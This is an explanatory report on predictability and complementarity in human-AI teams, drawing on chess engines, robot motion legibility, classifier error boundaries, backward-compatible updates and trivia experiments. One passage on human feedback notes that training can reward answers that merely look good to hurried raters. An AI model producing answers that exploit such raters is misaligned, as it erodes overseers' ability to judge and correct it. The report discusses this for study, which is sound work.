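# Predictability and complementarity in AI systems that extend human abilities

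## The problem and the terms it needs

People use AI systems to plan, calculate, diagnose or decide better than they would unaided. Two properties matter in such a system. Predictability is how well its user can foresee something about it, such as its next action or when it will err. Complementarity is the gain when the person and the system together do better than either does alone. A designer would like both, but chess is a simple case in which it is hard to have both.

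Suppose a club player gets stuck in a practice game and asks a program for a move. She could ask Maia, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built from records of games between people on the website Lichess (*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020). An ordinary chess engine looks for the move most likely to win, whereas Maia estimates the move that a person at a chosen skill level will play. Set to her own level, it suggests roughly what she would have played anyway, mistakes included. She could instead ask Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero that is far stronger than any human player. Leela's move is better, in the sense that a player of Leela's strength would win more often after it. But its benefit depends on what she plays over the next several turns. After her opponent replies, there is only one good continuation, and she cannot find it. She may well end up worse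 off than if she had played her own move.

Chess commentators call out an "engine move" when only a computer would make it. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes players who routinely take such moves as recommendations and then cannot follow them up. More generally, a system adds little to what a user could do alone if she can foresee its every action, but if it goes far beyond her abilities, it may produce results that she cannot follow, judge or build on.

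In the chess case, it matters that she takes the game back after one move. If she copied Leela's choice at every turn, she would probably win, but Leela would be the one playing. The difficulty arises in shared work, where the person has to work with what the system has produced, and Hamade and colleagues built their experiments around that handover.

### Two early proposals

People wanted machines to supplement human thinking before any machine could surpass it. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave this wish an early and influential form in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960). He complained that programmers of his day had to foresee every alternative, and that the whole process stopped when an unforeseen one arose. Such a computer was of little help with a problem that its user could not yet formulate. Licklider wanted one that would join in trial and error, find flaws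 in the user's reasoning, and surprise the user by "revealing unexpected turns in the solution".

To find out where a machine could help, Licklider kept a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957, though he admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, on searching, calculating, plotting and instructing an assistant how to plot. To compare six experiments on how noise affects speech intelligibility, he spent several hours putting the data into comparable form, because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. It then took him only a few seconds to see what he needed to know.

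Licklider therefore had people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while the computer did the routine work between decisions, which took far longer than the decisions themselves. He saw the differences between people and computers as an opportunity for each to supply what the other lacked. This arrangement works only if a person can judge the computer's output once it is in front of him, which Licklider hardly had to defend in 1960. A person can judge a finished graph this way, but a club player cannot judge Leela's move.

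Licklider thought the partnership between humans and machines might be temporary. He considered it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the human brain in most of the functions then thought unique to it, and he left open whether the partnership would last ten years or five hundred.

Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a broader programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the United States Air Force. He defined augmenting human intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for his needs, and derive solutions, including solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble. His example is an architect working at a screen with a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk". The architect sketches an excavation in a hillside, adds walls and floors, and asks for the view from the road. The clerk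 calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect would probably not have worked this out unaided, but he understands it at once and knows what to do about it.

Engelbart also had a theory of why this sort of help works. He argued that people learn and act in small steps rather than large leaps, and that each step depends on the ones before. Tools, language, methods and training break a large problem into steps that a person can take, and the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person and aids. In his account, the size of each step is limited but the total distance is not, since people do solve problems far larger than any single step. The trouble with the engine's move, on this view, is that it is a leap, made without the intermediate steps that would let the player carry on from it.

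### Both aims in one statement

*Building machines that learn and think with people* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) calls for both predictability and complementarity. It proposes "thought partners", systems that are more than tools and think with a person, "built to meet our expectations and complement our limitations". *Toward Complementary Intelligence*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, calls for a similar pairing of human interpretability with the scale and precision of machines.

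Collins and colleagues turn the phrase into three requirements. "You understand me" means that the system should grasp the user's goals, plans, limited resources and beliefs (including false ones), and adapt its approach to an expert, a layperson or a child. "I understand you" means that the system should act in a way the user can follow and communicate in a way that comes naturally to people. "We understand the world" means that the system should be accurate and knowledgeable, and that both partners should share a picture of the task. The "we" signals that the partnership should be more than the sum of its parts.

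When person and system know about the same amount, nothing obvious prevents the system from meeting all three requirements. That changes when the system knows more, as the chess programs show. Maia does well on "I understand you", because its moves are the ones a player of her level would make. It also meets "you understand me" in a narrow sense, because it models players of that level, though it doesn't model what she in particular is trying to do. It does poorly on accuracy. Leela is accurate but meets neither of the other two requirements.

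So the main tension is between "I understand you" and the demand for accuracy. The more a system's advice depends on knowledge the user lacks, the less of it she can follow using what she already knows. "We understand the world" also conflicts with accuracy if the most accurate account of a position, or of a tumour, uses distinctions for which the user has no concept. A system that keeps to the shared picture then has to leave something out. "You understand me" seems compatible with accuracy, since a system could have a perfect model of its user's goals and limits and still be accurate. That model would show where her knowledge ends, but not what to do with the knowledge beyond that point.

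The paper's medical example has the same difficulty. Collins and colleagues imagine a partner that models the doctor, the patient and the care team, and that also combines more evidence than a doctor could hold in mind to inform diagnosis and treatment. The system is worth having because of this second ability, but the doctor therefore cannot repeat the weighing of evidence herself and has to judge the conclusion some other way. Collins and colleagues treat the three requirements as a joint specification for engineers and acknowledge that no medical system yet meets them, but they do not rank the requirements for cases where they conflict.

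### Terms

Automation means that a machine does a task in a person's place. Augmentation means that a person does better with the system than without it. *Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) finds both in business use. Some systems take over tasks that machines can do alone, and others supply a prediction that a person weighs before deciding. The boundary is less clear in practice. Licklider had already noticed systems that were meant to be fully automated but fell short, so people stayed on to help the machine by doing whatever had proved infeasible to automate.

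Augmentation is a modest standard, because it only requires that a person do better with the system than without it. If a player wins more games with an engine's advice, the engine has augmented her, even if it would have won more without her. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, therefore distinguish "human augmentation" from "human-AI synergy", in which the pair does better than both the person alone and the system alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update of that work, uses the same two terms. This report uses "complementarity" to mean synergy in that sense.

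McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg give several reasons why people keep taking part in a field after machines surpass them. The transition may be long, the law may require human oversight of important decisions, and people may enjoy the activity. The last reason applies to chess, where engines are stronger than players, and the first two apply to medicine.

A mental model is a person's working picture of what a system will do and where it fails. *Human-AI Symbiosis* (2021), a survey of research on human-AI teams, says this picture can include the system's goals, intentions, capabilities and errors, and may not match the actual system. When it doesn't match, a designer can make the system behave as the user expects, or make it communicate something that changes the user's expectation. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) gives reasons why an accurate picture is hard to form. AI systems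 can differ from human colleagues in speed, scale, memory and how their performance changes on unfamiliar cases. They also lack the usual social and institutional cues, such as the job title and reputation that help a newcomer to a hospital guess when to trust a colleague.

Reliance is how often a person follows the system's advice. Whether a high rate is good depends on how often the advice is right, and in which cases. Collins and colleagues warn that people may over-rely on a system and fail to develop their own critical thinking, or under-rely on it because nobody has taught them how to use it. They also point to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which addresses whether people who use high-risk systems can interpret the output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Users need an accurate mental model of the system to follow its advice where it is sound and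 overrule it elsewhere, because without one they can only trust or distrust it in general.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) distinguishes complementarity from reliance by requiring that the partners exchange information. Their joint answer need not match what either would have given alone. This condition is stricter than requiring the pair to outperform each partner, which a person can achieve just by choosing well, case by case, between her own answer and the system's.

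The remaining term is "human policy". In the study of sequential decisions, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. A human policy is the set of probabilities with which people choose those actions. In a given chess position, half of all club players might develop a knight, a third might capture a pawn, and the rest might choose among a dozen other moves. Researchers usually learn these probabilities from records of human choices, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did for the chess model Maia. Maia uses the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero, but it was trained on human games instead of games against itself, and it doesn't search through future positions.

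A human policy is always specific to some group of people. The original Maia consists of nine models, one for each band of playing strength, while its successor, *Maia-2* (2024), is a single model that takes both players' skill levels as input. Matching a group's level of performance is not enough to match its policy. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg point out that a person and a program can be right equally often and still decide very differently on individual cases. For example, an engine weakened until it loses as often as a club player may still play moves that no club player would consider.

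### Why the question belongs to alignment theory

Alignment theory studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. That involves directing the systems and judging their work, and both become harder when people could not have done it themselves.

Licklider observed that instructions to the computers of 1960 specified courses, the exact steps in order, while instructions to people specify goals, with a criterion by which the person can tell that the job is done. Someone who specifies a goal does not know the actions beforehand, as she would if she specified a course. She can get solutions she did not have to think of, but she must rely on the criterion to judge them. People now direct AI systems largely by goals, so a good deal depends on whether they can recognise success.

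Current training methods assume that people can judge a model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate outputs, and training then makes the preferred kind more likely. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) observes that oversight of AI still ultimately depends on human judgement, while the outputs grow longer, more complex and more strategically optimised. It describes the human judge as fast becoming the weak link. When a tired or hurried rater approves a flawed answer, her approval becomes part of the signal that shapes the next model. If she consistently errs in the same direction, training rewards answers that look good to her over better ones.

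The chess player is better placed than this rater because her game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so she finds out whether the advice helped. Someone who reviews an AI agent's plan for a hidden hazard may never get such a result, or may get it only after the harm. The reviewer could protect herself by approving only what she would have written herself, but she would lose most of what the system could add. Shi and colleagues start from the premise that if people and models make different mistakes, their combined judgement could be more reliable than either alone. For that to work, the reviewer has to understand enough of the output to form her own view. Otherwise she can only guess or defer to the system, and her approval adds no further check.

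## What it means for an AI system to be predictable

When people call a system predictable, they may mean that they can foresee what it will do next, which cases it will get wrong, or how the whole task will end. A system can be easy to predict in one of these ways and hard to predict in the others.

Someone who types 4,817 × 396 into a pocket calculator doesn't know the answer in advance, but she is sure that the result, 1,907,532, will be right. She also knows the few cases in which the calculator will fail, such as a number too long for the display. She can therefore use the answer at once, without following how the circuit produced it.

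A club player playing the chess engine Leela cannot predict its next move, but she can be almost certain that she will lose. A friend who never learnt the rules could predict this from Leela's record. That record is a much poorer guide to the result when the player takes over after a single move, as in the practice game.

A regular user of a chatbot can predict that its answers will have an even tone and tidy paragraphs. She will find it much harder to predict which answers will be false, because those are written in the same style.

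The kind of predictability that matters most depends on the job. A person working beside a robot arm needs to foresee its next movement. A doctor reading a program's recommendation needs to know whether to believe it, rather than to forecast it.

### Predictable and legible movement

Roboticists have been more precise than most about what it means to foresee actions. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) separated two properties that earlier work had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer can work out the goal quickly and confidently while the movement is still under way. This sense of "legible" is narrower than the one used for a plan or a proof, which means easy to follow or check.

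An action is predictable when an observer who knows the goal can infer the action, and legible when an observer who sees the action can infer the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this difference to handwriting. People write predictably in a diary, by habit and with little effort, and legibly when somebody else has to read the page.

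If there is only one object on a table, a robot arm that reaches straight for it is both predictable and legible. With two objects close together, the straight reach is still predictable, because an observer who knew the target would expect it. But it is less legible, because the arm points roughly at both objects for much of the way and she can't tell which one the robot is going to grasp. If the arm swings out to the right, she can tell early on that the target is the object on the right, but she wouldn't have expected that path.

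Dragan and Srinivasa formalize this by assuming that the observer expects efficient motion. Each path has a cost C, such as its length, and a predictability score of exp(−C), so the most predictable path to a goal is the lowest-cost one. For legibility, they apply Bayes' rule to the part of the path the observer has already seen to estimate how likely each goal is. A goal stays likely if the path so far could be the start of an efficient route to it, and becomes unlikely if the hand would now have to make a long detour to get there.

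A robot's path can make its goal clearer while being less predictable. Suppose two cups stand 60 centimetres in front of the robot's hand, one 10 centimetres to the left of centre and the other 10 centimetres to the right, and the robot is going to pick up the right one. Measure path length in units of 5 centimetres and, to keep the arithmetic simple, count only the shortest way on from any point (the full model adds up all the ways on). When the hand is halfway along the straight line to the right cup, switching to the left cup would add only about 3 centimetres to the shortest path there from the start. The observer should then give the right cup a probability of about 65 per cent. If the hand instead swings out to a point 15 centimetres right of centre at the same stage, the detour would be about 12 centimetres for the left cup and about 3 for the right. The probability of the right cup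 rises to about 85 per cent, but the path is about 3 centimetres longer than the straight one, and its predictability score is only a little over half as high.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on people new to robots, using a simulated point, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human as the moving figure. The two properties conflicted in practice as well as in theory. Exaggerating the motion also helped only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), they let the planner depart from the expected path only within a set region. Legibility rose significantly within that region, but motion outside it confused people and made them significantly less confident that they knew what the robot was about to do.

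A partner sometimes does better by acting in ways people don't expect. A moderately surprising movement can give them information they need, provided they can still make sense of it. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, class legible motion as implicit communication, because the robot changes a person's beliefs through its choice of behaviour rather than a message. They point out that a designer can also use such methods to hide a robot's goal from an adversary.

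All of this depends on knowing what the observer considers efficient. Dragan and Srinivasa name finding the right cost function for each observer as a key open problem. The problem is fairly tractable for a reaching arm, since most people expect a hand to move more or less straight to a cup. It is harder for a chess engine's move, because a club player cannot work out the efficient route to the goal.

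### Learning where a system errs

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) examined a simple and common form of teamwork, in which an AI system recommends an action and a person accepts or overrides it. In their example, a doctor must decide whether to put a patient into a special but costly outpatient programme. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, predicts whether the patient will soon be back in hospital.

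The classifier's error boundary is a function that gives, for every input, whether the recommendation is correct. This differs from the decision boundary, which separates the patients for whom the classifier recommends the programme from the rest. The doctor's mental model can have the same form as the error boundary, giving whether she trusts the classifier in each case. Wherever her mental model differs from the true error boundary, she will either accept a wrong recommendation or reject a correct one.

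Bansal and colleagues built a game called CAJA to see how people learn such a boundary. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes move along an assembly line, and an AI system named Marvin labels each one as defective or not. The player can accept Marvin's label or press a "compute" button that always gives the right answer. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. The game assigns the true labels at random, so players can't become experts on the objects and can only do well by learning when Marvin is wrong.

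One worker's record shows how that learning happens. Marvin mislabelled all small circles. After an early loss, the worker began to override it on small red circles, but she kept accepting its labels for small blue ones and lost money on those. She learnt to override the blue ones as well, then made a mistake on another red one. She made most of her mistakes in roughly the first 45 rounds, and after that she distrusted Marvin's label for every small circle, whatever the colour.

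Bansal and colleagues then varied the boundary. Players scored higher when a single rule covered Marvin's mistakes, such as "red and square", than when there were two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Scores also generally fell as the objects gained visible features, since players had more possible rules to consider.

In a companion paper, the same group reports that boundaries with fewer conditions are easier to learn, but fewer conditions do not always raise the team's score. In *Beyond Accuracy*, adding a condition to a single rule raised the score when the number of visible features was held fixed, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific. The score in this game depends on how much harm a mistaken belief does as well as how easily a player forms a correct one. The safer conclusion is that one rule is better than several alternatives.

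Randomness in Marvin's errors hurt players' performance more, and how much depended on which objects it affected. In some versions Marvin erred on only 85 or 70 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on any others. Players still improved, and the share choosing the best action eventually reached 100 per cent, though they were slower to trust Marvin in the 70 per cent version. In another version Marvin erred on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15 per cent of those that didn't. Players hardly improved, and the share choosing correctly stayed close to half, because they could no longer infer from a single mistake that the object fitted the rule.

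Each condition had 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not really trying. That probably makes the boundaries look somewhat easier to learn than they were.

Errors can look random to a user even when they follow a strict rule. A doctor may know that a patient isn't taking his tablets, a fact missing from the electronic record, while a classifier may use recent test results that she hasn't seen. If the classifier fails on patients with a certain pattern of results, she can't spot the pattern. In this case, the difference in information makes the classifier's errors harder to foresee, but it also lets the two complement each other and is one of the best reasons to combine them.

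Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider how predictable a model's errors are when choosing between models. If a slightly less accurate model makes more predictable errors, its users may make up the difference by overriding it when it is wrong. Developers would have to estimate case by case how much accuracy to give up. Another approach is to train the model directly to improve the joint performance of the user and the model.

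### When an update moves the errors

Even a well-learnt boundary is useful only while it stays the same. The companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), returns to the example of the doctor. Her classifier is 95 per cent accurate, and after a year she has learnt that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98 per cent accurate but errs on elderly patients. Nobody tells her about the new errors, so she may take the wrong action for some of those patients.

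A more accurate classifier can make the team that uses it less accurate. As an extreme example, suppose the old classifier was wrong 5 per cent of the time but never about elderly patients. The doctor accepted its answers for them and checked every other case herself without error, so the team made no mistakes. The new classifier is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, but all its errors are on elderly patients. If the doctor keeps working the same way, the team is now wrong in 2 per cent of cases.

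Bansal and colleagues borrow the idea of backward compatibility from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older software still runs with it. They call an update locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new system is right wherever she trusted the old one and it was right. An update is globally compatible if the new system is right in every case where the old one was, so that it cannot upset any user's mental model. Since full compatibility is hard to achieve, they also define a compatibility score:

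C(h₁, h₂) = (cases that both h₁ and h₂ get right) ÷ (cases that h₁ gets right)

Here h₁ is the old classifier and h₂ is the new one. If the old one was right on 80 cases out of 100, and the new one is right on 70 of those 80 and 18 of the other 20, accuracy has risen from 80 to 88 per cent. The compatibility score is 70/80, or 0.875. A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors.

The score does not measure where the new errors fall. In the hospital example it cannot drop below about 0.98, because the new classifier errs on only 2 per cent of patients. The update is still dangerous, since the few new errors occur in cases the doctor has stopped checking. Local compatibility captures this, but it requires the developer to know what each user believes, which is rarely practical for a system with many users.

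To produce more compatible updates, Bansal and colleagues change the quantity that training tries to make small. Ordinary training minimises a loss L, which is larger the less probability the classifier gives to the correct answer. They add a second term:

L_c = L + λD

The term D, which they call dissonance, equals the ordinary loss on cases that the old classifier got right and zero on all others. The number λ sets the weight of D. At λ = 0 training is unchanged, and at λ = 1 a mistake on a case that the old classifier got right adds twice as much to the loss as the same mistake elsewhere. They also tried training the new classifier to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this worked less well because the old classifier was less accurate and its probabilities were a poorer guide to how often it was right.

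An experiment using the CAJA game tested whether compatibility matters to people. Each player worked with Marvin for 150 rounds. Marvin began at 80 per cent accuracy, a level at which players earn nothing on average whether they accept every label or compute every answer. At round 75, an update raised its accuracy to 85 per cent. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same. For a second group, it gained a condition that introduced no new errors, for example by going from "blue and square" to "small, blue and square". For a third group, the new boundary included new errors.

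The compatible update raised the team's performance. With the incompatible update, players did worse than they would have done with the old, less accurate Marvin, because their performance suffered while they relearned the boundary.

The payoffs largely explain this result. A player who knows the boundary perfectly earns an average of 3.2 cents a round when Marvin is 80 per cent accurate and 3.4 cents when it is 85 per cent accurate. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the update is worth at most 15 cents, while accepting one wrong label costs 16 cents. With milder penalties or a much longer game, the more accurate Marvin might well have increased players' earnings. Bansal and colleagues chose the steep penalty to imitate high-stakes work such as medicine, and their result is most relevant to such work.

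They also checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates on real data. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The three tasks were to predict whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay, and whether a patient would die in hospital. They used both logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a small neural network. Performance in the table is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

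| Task | Logistic regression: performance | Compatibility | Neural network: performance | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.76 |

The lowest score, 0.40, means that the new classifier misclassified 60 per cent of the cases the old one got right, even though it was better at ranking patients. The neural network scored 0.76 on the same task, so the low score depends on the method as well as the task. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a bigger change than many routine updates. But none of the six updates came close to a score of 1, and ordinary training does nothing to encourage such a score.

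With the added term, the developers could raise compatibility up to a point with little loss in performance. Beyond that point, each further gain reduced performance more. So for these classifiers, there is a trade-off between keeping errors where users expect them and making fewer errors.

A developer could instead retrain the users. Bansal and colleagues doubt that retraining alone would be enough, because updates may be frequent, experts have little time, and a change in a classifier's errors may be impossible to summarize in a way people can understand. Showing users the classifier's confidence could also help if it is accurate, but it often isn't.

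### Agents that look more capable than they are

Marvin's failures follow rules simple enough for a player to write on a card. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) worked with agents that were harder to understand, as part of an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency.

Researchers misjudged an agent they had trained to play Amidar, an old Atari video game. It appeared to play cleverly, turning into a side street at the last moment to avoid an enemy. But when they tried to explain its choices by asking what it would have done in slightly different situations, they got no sensible answers. Its score then plummeted when they removed some enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited. The agent had memorised good actions for the situations it usually met rather than learning a general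 rule. Anyone who had watched it play would have expected it to handle these changes, as a person who played that well would.

For their main user study, Druce and colleagues used a small custom scenario in the strategy game StarCraft 2. The player defended a base with two groups of five marines, and could control both groups herself or hand one over to an AI agent. The participants had between 50 and 100 hours' experience of the game. The researchers built failures into the agent so that it did badly against about a third of the waves of attackers. For example, whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, the agent stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy.

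Participants quickly formed mental models of the agent, and many of these models were badly wrong. After a few failures, some participants declared the agent terrible and were reluctant to use it at all. Others understood a correct explanation of a failure but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. Many explained the agent's behaviour in human terms, saying for example that it was "scared of the big enemies". One participant described an elaborate tactic of going for the biggest enemy, when in other cases the agent simply attacked whatever was nearest.

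The researchers found no evidence that participants' mental models or performance improved significantly through play alone. Both improved after participants received explanations of the agent's actions, a tutorial, and contrasting examples of good and bad play. They then got better at choosing when to use the agent. Some also worked around its faults, which required them to foresee a failure and know its cause. For instance, they positioned their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter.

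Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI system may make for a better team than a complex and more capable one. Their experiment did not test this, because it compared people before and after explanations rather than a simple agent with a complex one. They also see explanation as a way for people to team up with the more capable system. The planted failures were probably easier to teach than those of the Amidar agent, because they had exact causes that an explanation could state, while the Amidar agent's play followed no general rule.

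### Foreseeing the errors of language models

A language model answers questions on almost any subject, so a user has to form a view of its errors across many tasks at once. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. The AI scores came from language models, now long out of date, that the researchers had chosen to match the human partners' accuracy on each topic.

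Before receiving any feedback, people expected the AI system to beat their own score by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat it by 0.8. Participants who learnt the true scores after each set adjusted their expectations within the first four to six sets and changed them little after that. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

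Participants' estimates for each topic matter more for predicting errors. Participants noticed that an AI system was better at some topics than at others, but they expected its abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's. They underestimated how much its scores differed between topics, and their estimates were still inaccurate after all 16 sets. A user who makes the same mistake will rely on a system too much where it is weak and too little where it is strong.

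*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a similar spillover between tasks. Over 7,200 trials in total, 240 participants used what appeared to be a single AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The researchers scripted the outputs to fix the accuracy on each task and compare people's beliefs with what Bayes' rule prescribes. Participants whose estimate of the system's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

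Carrying a belief over from one task to another can be reasonable. If systems that are good at grammar also tend to be good at planning, success at one is some evidence about the other. In this experiment, the researchers set each task's accuracy separately, so this inference was unfounded, but users couldn't have known that.

Within a task, people updated their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule implies. Suppose a user's initial belief is equivalent to having seen ten trials, seven of them successes, and she then sees ten successes in a row. Bayes' rule would raise her estimate from 70 to 85 per cent, but at half the rate it would rise to about 78 per cent. These beliefs were the main influence on whether participants accepted the system's output.

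Neither experiment measures how well people foresee the individual mistakes of a current language model. Kelly and colleagues asked for total scores, and Biswas and colleagues used scripted outputs. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026), a human-factors paper, also points out that there is little work on which patterns of error are easiest to foresee. The experiments do suggest that people learn slowly from ordinary use, and partly from the wrong tasks. If the provider meanwhile replaces the model with one that errs in different places, users may have to start learning again while holding old beliefs that they are slow to give up.

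## What it means for an AI system to complement a person

Knowing where a system makes mistakes is little help to a person who makes mistakes in the same cases. A doctor who overrides a classifier in exactly the cases it gets wrong improves the outcome only if her own answers in those cases are better. So a system can be predictable and still add nothing, and how much it could add depends on how its errors compare with hers.

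Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, define complementarity in terms of a loss, a number that measures how far decisions are from the truth. It might be the share of wrong answers or the average error of a price estimate. They compute it over the same set of cases for the person alone, for the AI system alone and for the two as a team. The team is complementary if

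L_team < min(L_human, L_AI)

Complementarity requires the team's loss to be lower than both the person's and the system's, whereas augmentation only requires it to be lower than the person's.

### One hundred yes-or-no cases

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. An AI system that copies her answers also gets 80 right, but it adds nothing because it never gives her a reason to reconsider.

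Now suppose that another system also gets 80 right, but its errors are independent of hers, so it is right on 80 per cent of the cases she gets right and 80 per cent of those she gets wrong. Both are then right on 64 cases, they disagree on 32, and both are wrong on 4. She can see which 32 cases they disagree on, but not who is right. If she tosses a coin for each of these, she gets 64 + 16 = 80, the same as before. If she picks the right answer in three of every four, she gets 88, and if she always does, 96. She can't get the last four by choosing between their answers, because both give the same wrong one.

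The same sum works for any two partners who are each right on 80 cases:

right answers = 80 + D × (q − ½)

Here D is the number of disagreements and q is the share she settles correctly. The table shows how the result changes with the overlap between her errors and the system's.

| The system's errors | Both right | Disagree | Both wrong | Random choice | Right three times in four | Perfect choice |
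|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as hers | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Half of them shared with her | 70 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Independent of hers | 64 | 32 | 4 | 80 | 88 | 96 |
| Never on the same case as hers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

A person and an AI system can do better together than either would alone only if they differ and the person can predict which of them is right when they disagree. A person who settles only 40 per cent of disagreements correctly does worse with a partner that differs from her more, because she has more chances to choose wrongly.

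Complementarity is harder to reach when the system is more accurate than the person. Suppose the system is right on 90 cases and she is right on 80, again with independent errors. They are both right on 72, only the system is right on 18, only she is right on 8, and both are wrong on 2. She can get 90 by always following the system. To beat that, she has to settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly, or about 69 per cent. Settling them by coin toss would give her 85 on average, which is augmentation but not complementarity. If the system is right on 98 cases, she has to settle more than 92 per cent of disagreements correctly, and even settling all of them correctly would add fewer than two right answers to the system's 98.

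Hemmer and colleagues divide the possible improvement in a similar way. In the example with two equal partners and independent errors, each partner makes 20 mistakes. On 16 of these, the other partner has the right answer. Hemmer and colleagues call these 16 the inherent potential, because the pair can realise it by choosing the right one of their two answers. The remaining 4 are the collaborative potential, which the pair can realise only by finding an answer that neither partner had. In their example, a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and an AI system finds no cancer. If the radiologist learns which regions of the scan influenced the system's output, or the system receives the patient's history, they may together reach the correct diagnosis, a benign tumour.

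### Different information and different capabilities

Hemmer and colleagues identify two sources of complementarity. Two partners can err on different cases because they have different information, or because they process the same information differently. A radiologist can talk to the patient, whereas a program may have only the scan. A driving system may have laser measurements that the driver can't perceive. People and AI models also differ in how they process information. People can pick up a task after a few trials and draw on a lifetime of experience, while an AI model usually needs many examples but can detect very small variations in the data.

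To test the effect of information, they asked people to estimate the listing prices of 15 houses. A model had learnt to predict prices from the street, the city, the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants gave their own estimate, saw the model's estimate with an uncertainty range, and then gave a final estimate. Of the 101 participants in the analysis, 48 also saw a photograph of each house. The model did not have the photographs. The table gives the average error, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

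| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,000 | $201,000 |
| Model alone | $163,000 | $163,000 |
| Person with model | $160,000 | $148,000 |

The pair's lead over the model was statistically significant only when participants saw the photographs. These participants were still much less accurate than the model when they worked alone, but they could improve on its estimates because they had some information it lacked. They also realised 45 per cent of the inherent potential, compared with 34 per cent in the other group. Hemmer and colleagues had thought this share might instead be lower with the photographs, since people who have information that a model lacks may be inclined to dismiss its advice.

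The participants had this advantage only because the researchers withheld the photographs from the model. If a developer gave the photographs to a system that reads images, much of the advantage might disappear. People are likely to keep such an advantage longer when nobody records the information, as when a patient mentions something in passing.

In the test of capabilities, participants sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, car or airplane. One group of 76 worked with an ordinary image classifier, and another of 68 worked with a "complementary" classifier, which the researchers had also trained on people's answers so that it would do better on pictures that people find hard. Each classifier mislabelled 4 of the 15 test pictures (26.7 per cent), but they mislabelled different ones. Working alone, participants in both groups were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Their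 error rate fell to 24.7 per cent with the ordinary classifier and to 14.6 per cent with the complementary one.

With the complementary classifier, the inherent potential was 24.8 percentage points instead of 6.4, and participants realised 89 per cent of it instead of 58 per cent. They didn't find out which answers were right, so they can't have learnt the classifier's error boundary as players of the CAJA game learnt Marvin's. More likely, they knew when they could recognise the picture themselves. Someone who plainly sees a dog can reject the label "car" without understanding how the classifier works, and when she can't make out the picture, she loses little by accepting the classifier's label. A person can therefore choose well by knowing her own strengths, as long as she isn't confident in cases where she is wrong.

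Participants also overrode some correct labels, and the net loss from decisions worse than the classifier's own grew from about 2 percentage points to about 10. On the full set of test pictures, the complementary classifier was wrong 33.75 per cent of the time, against 26.66 per cent for the ordinary one. The experiment didn't reflect this gap because the researchers picked 15 pictures on which the two were equally accurate. The result shows how valuable difference can be at equal accuracy, but not how much accuracy a developer should give up to get it.

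### The record across many experiments

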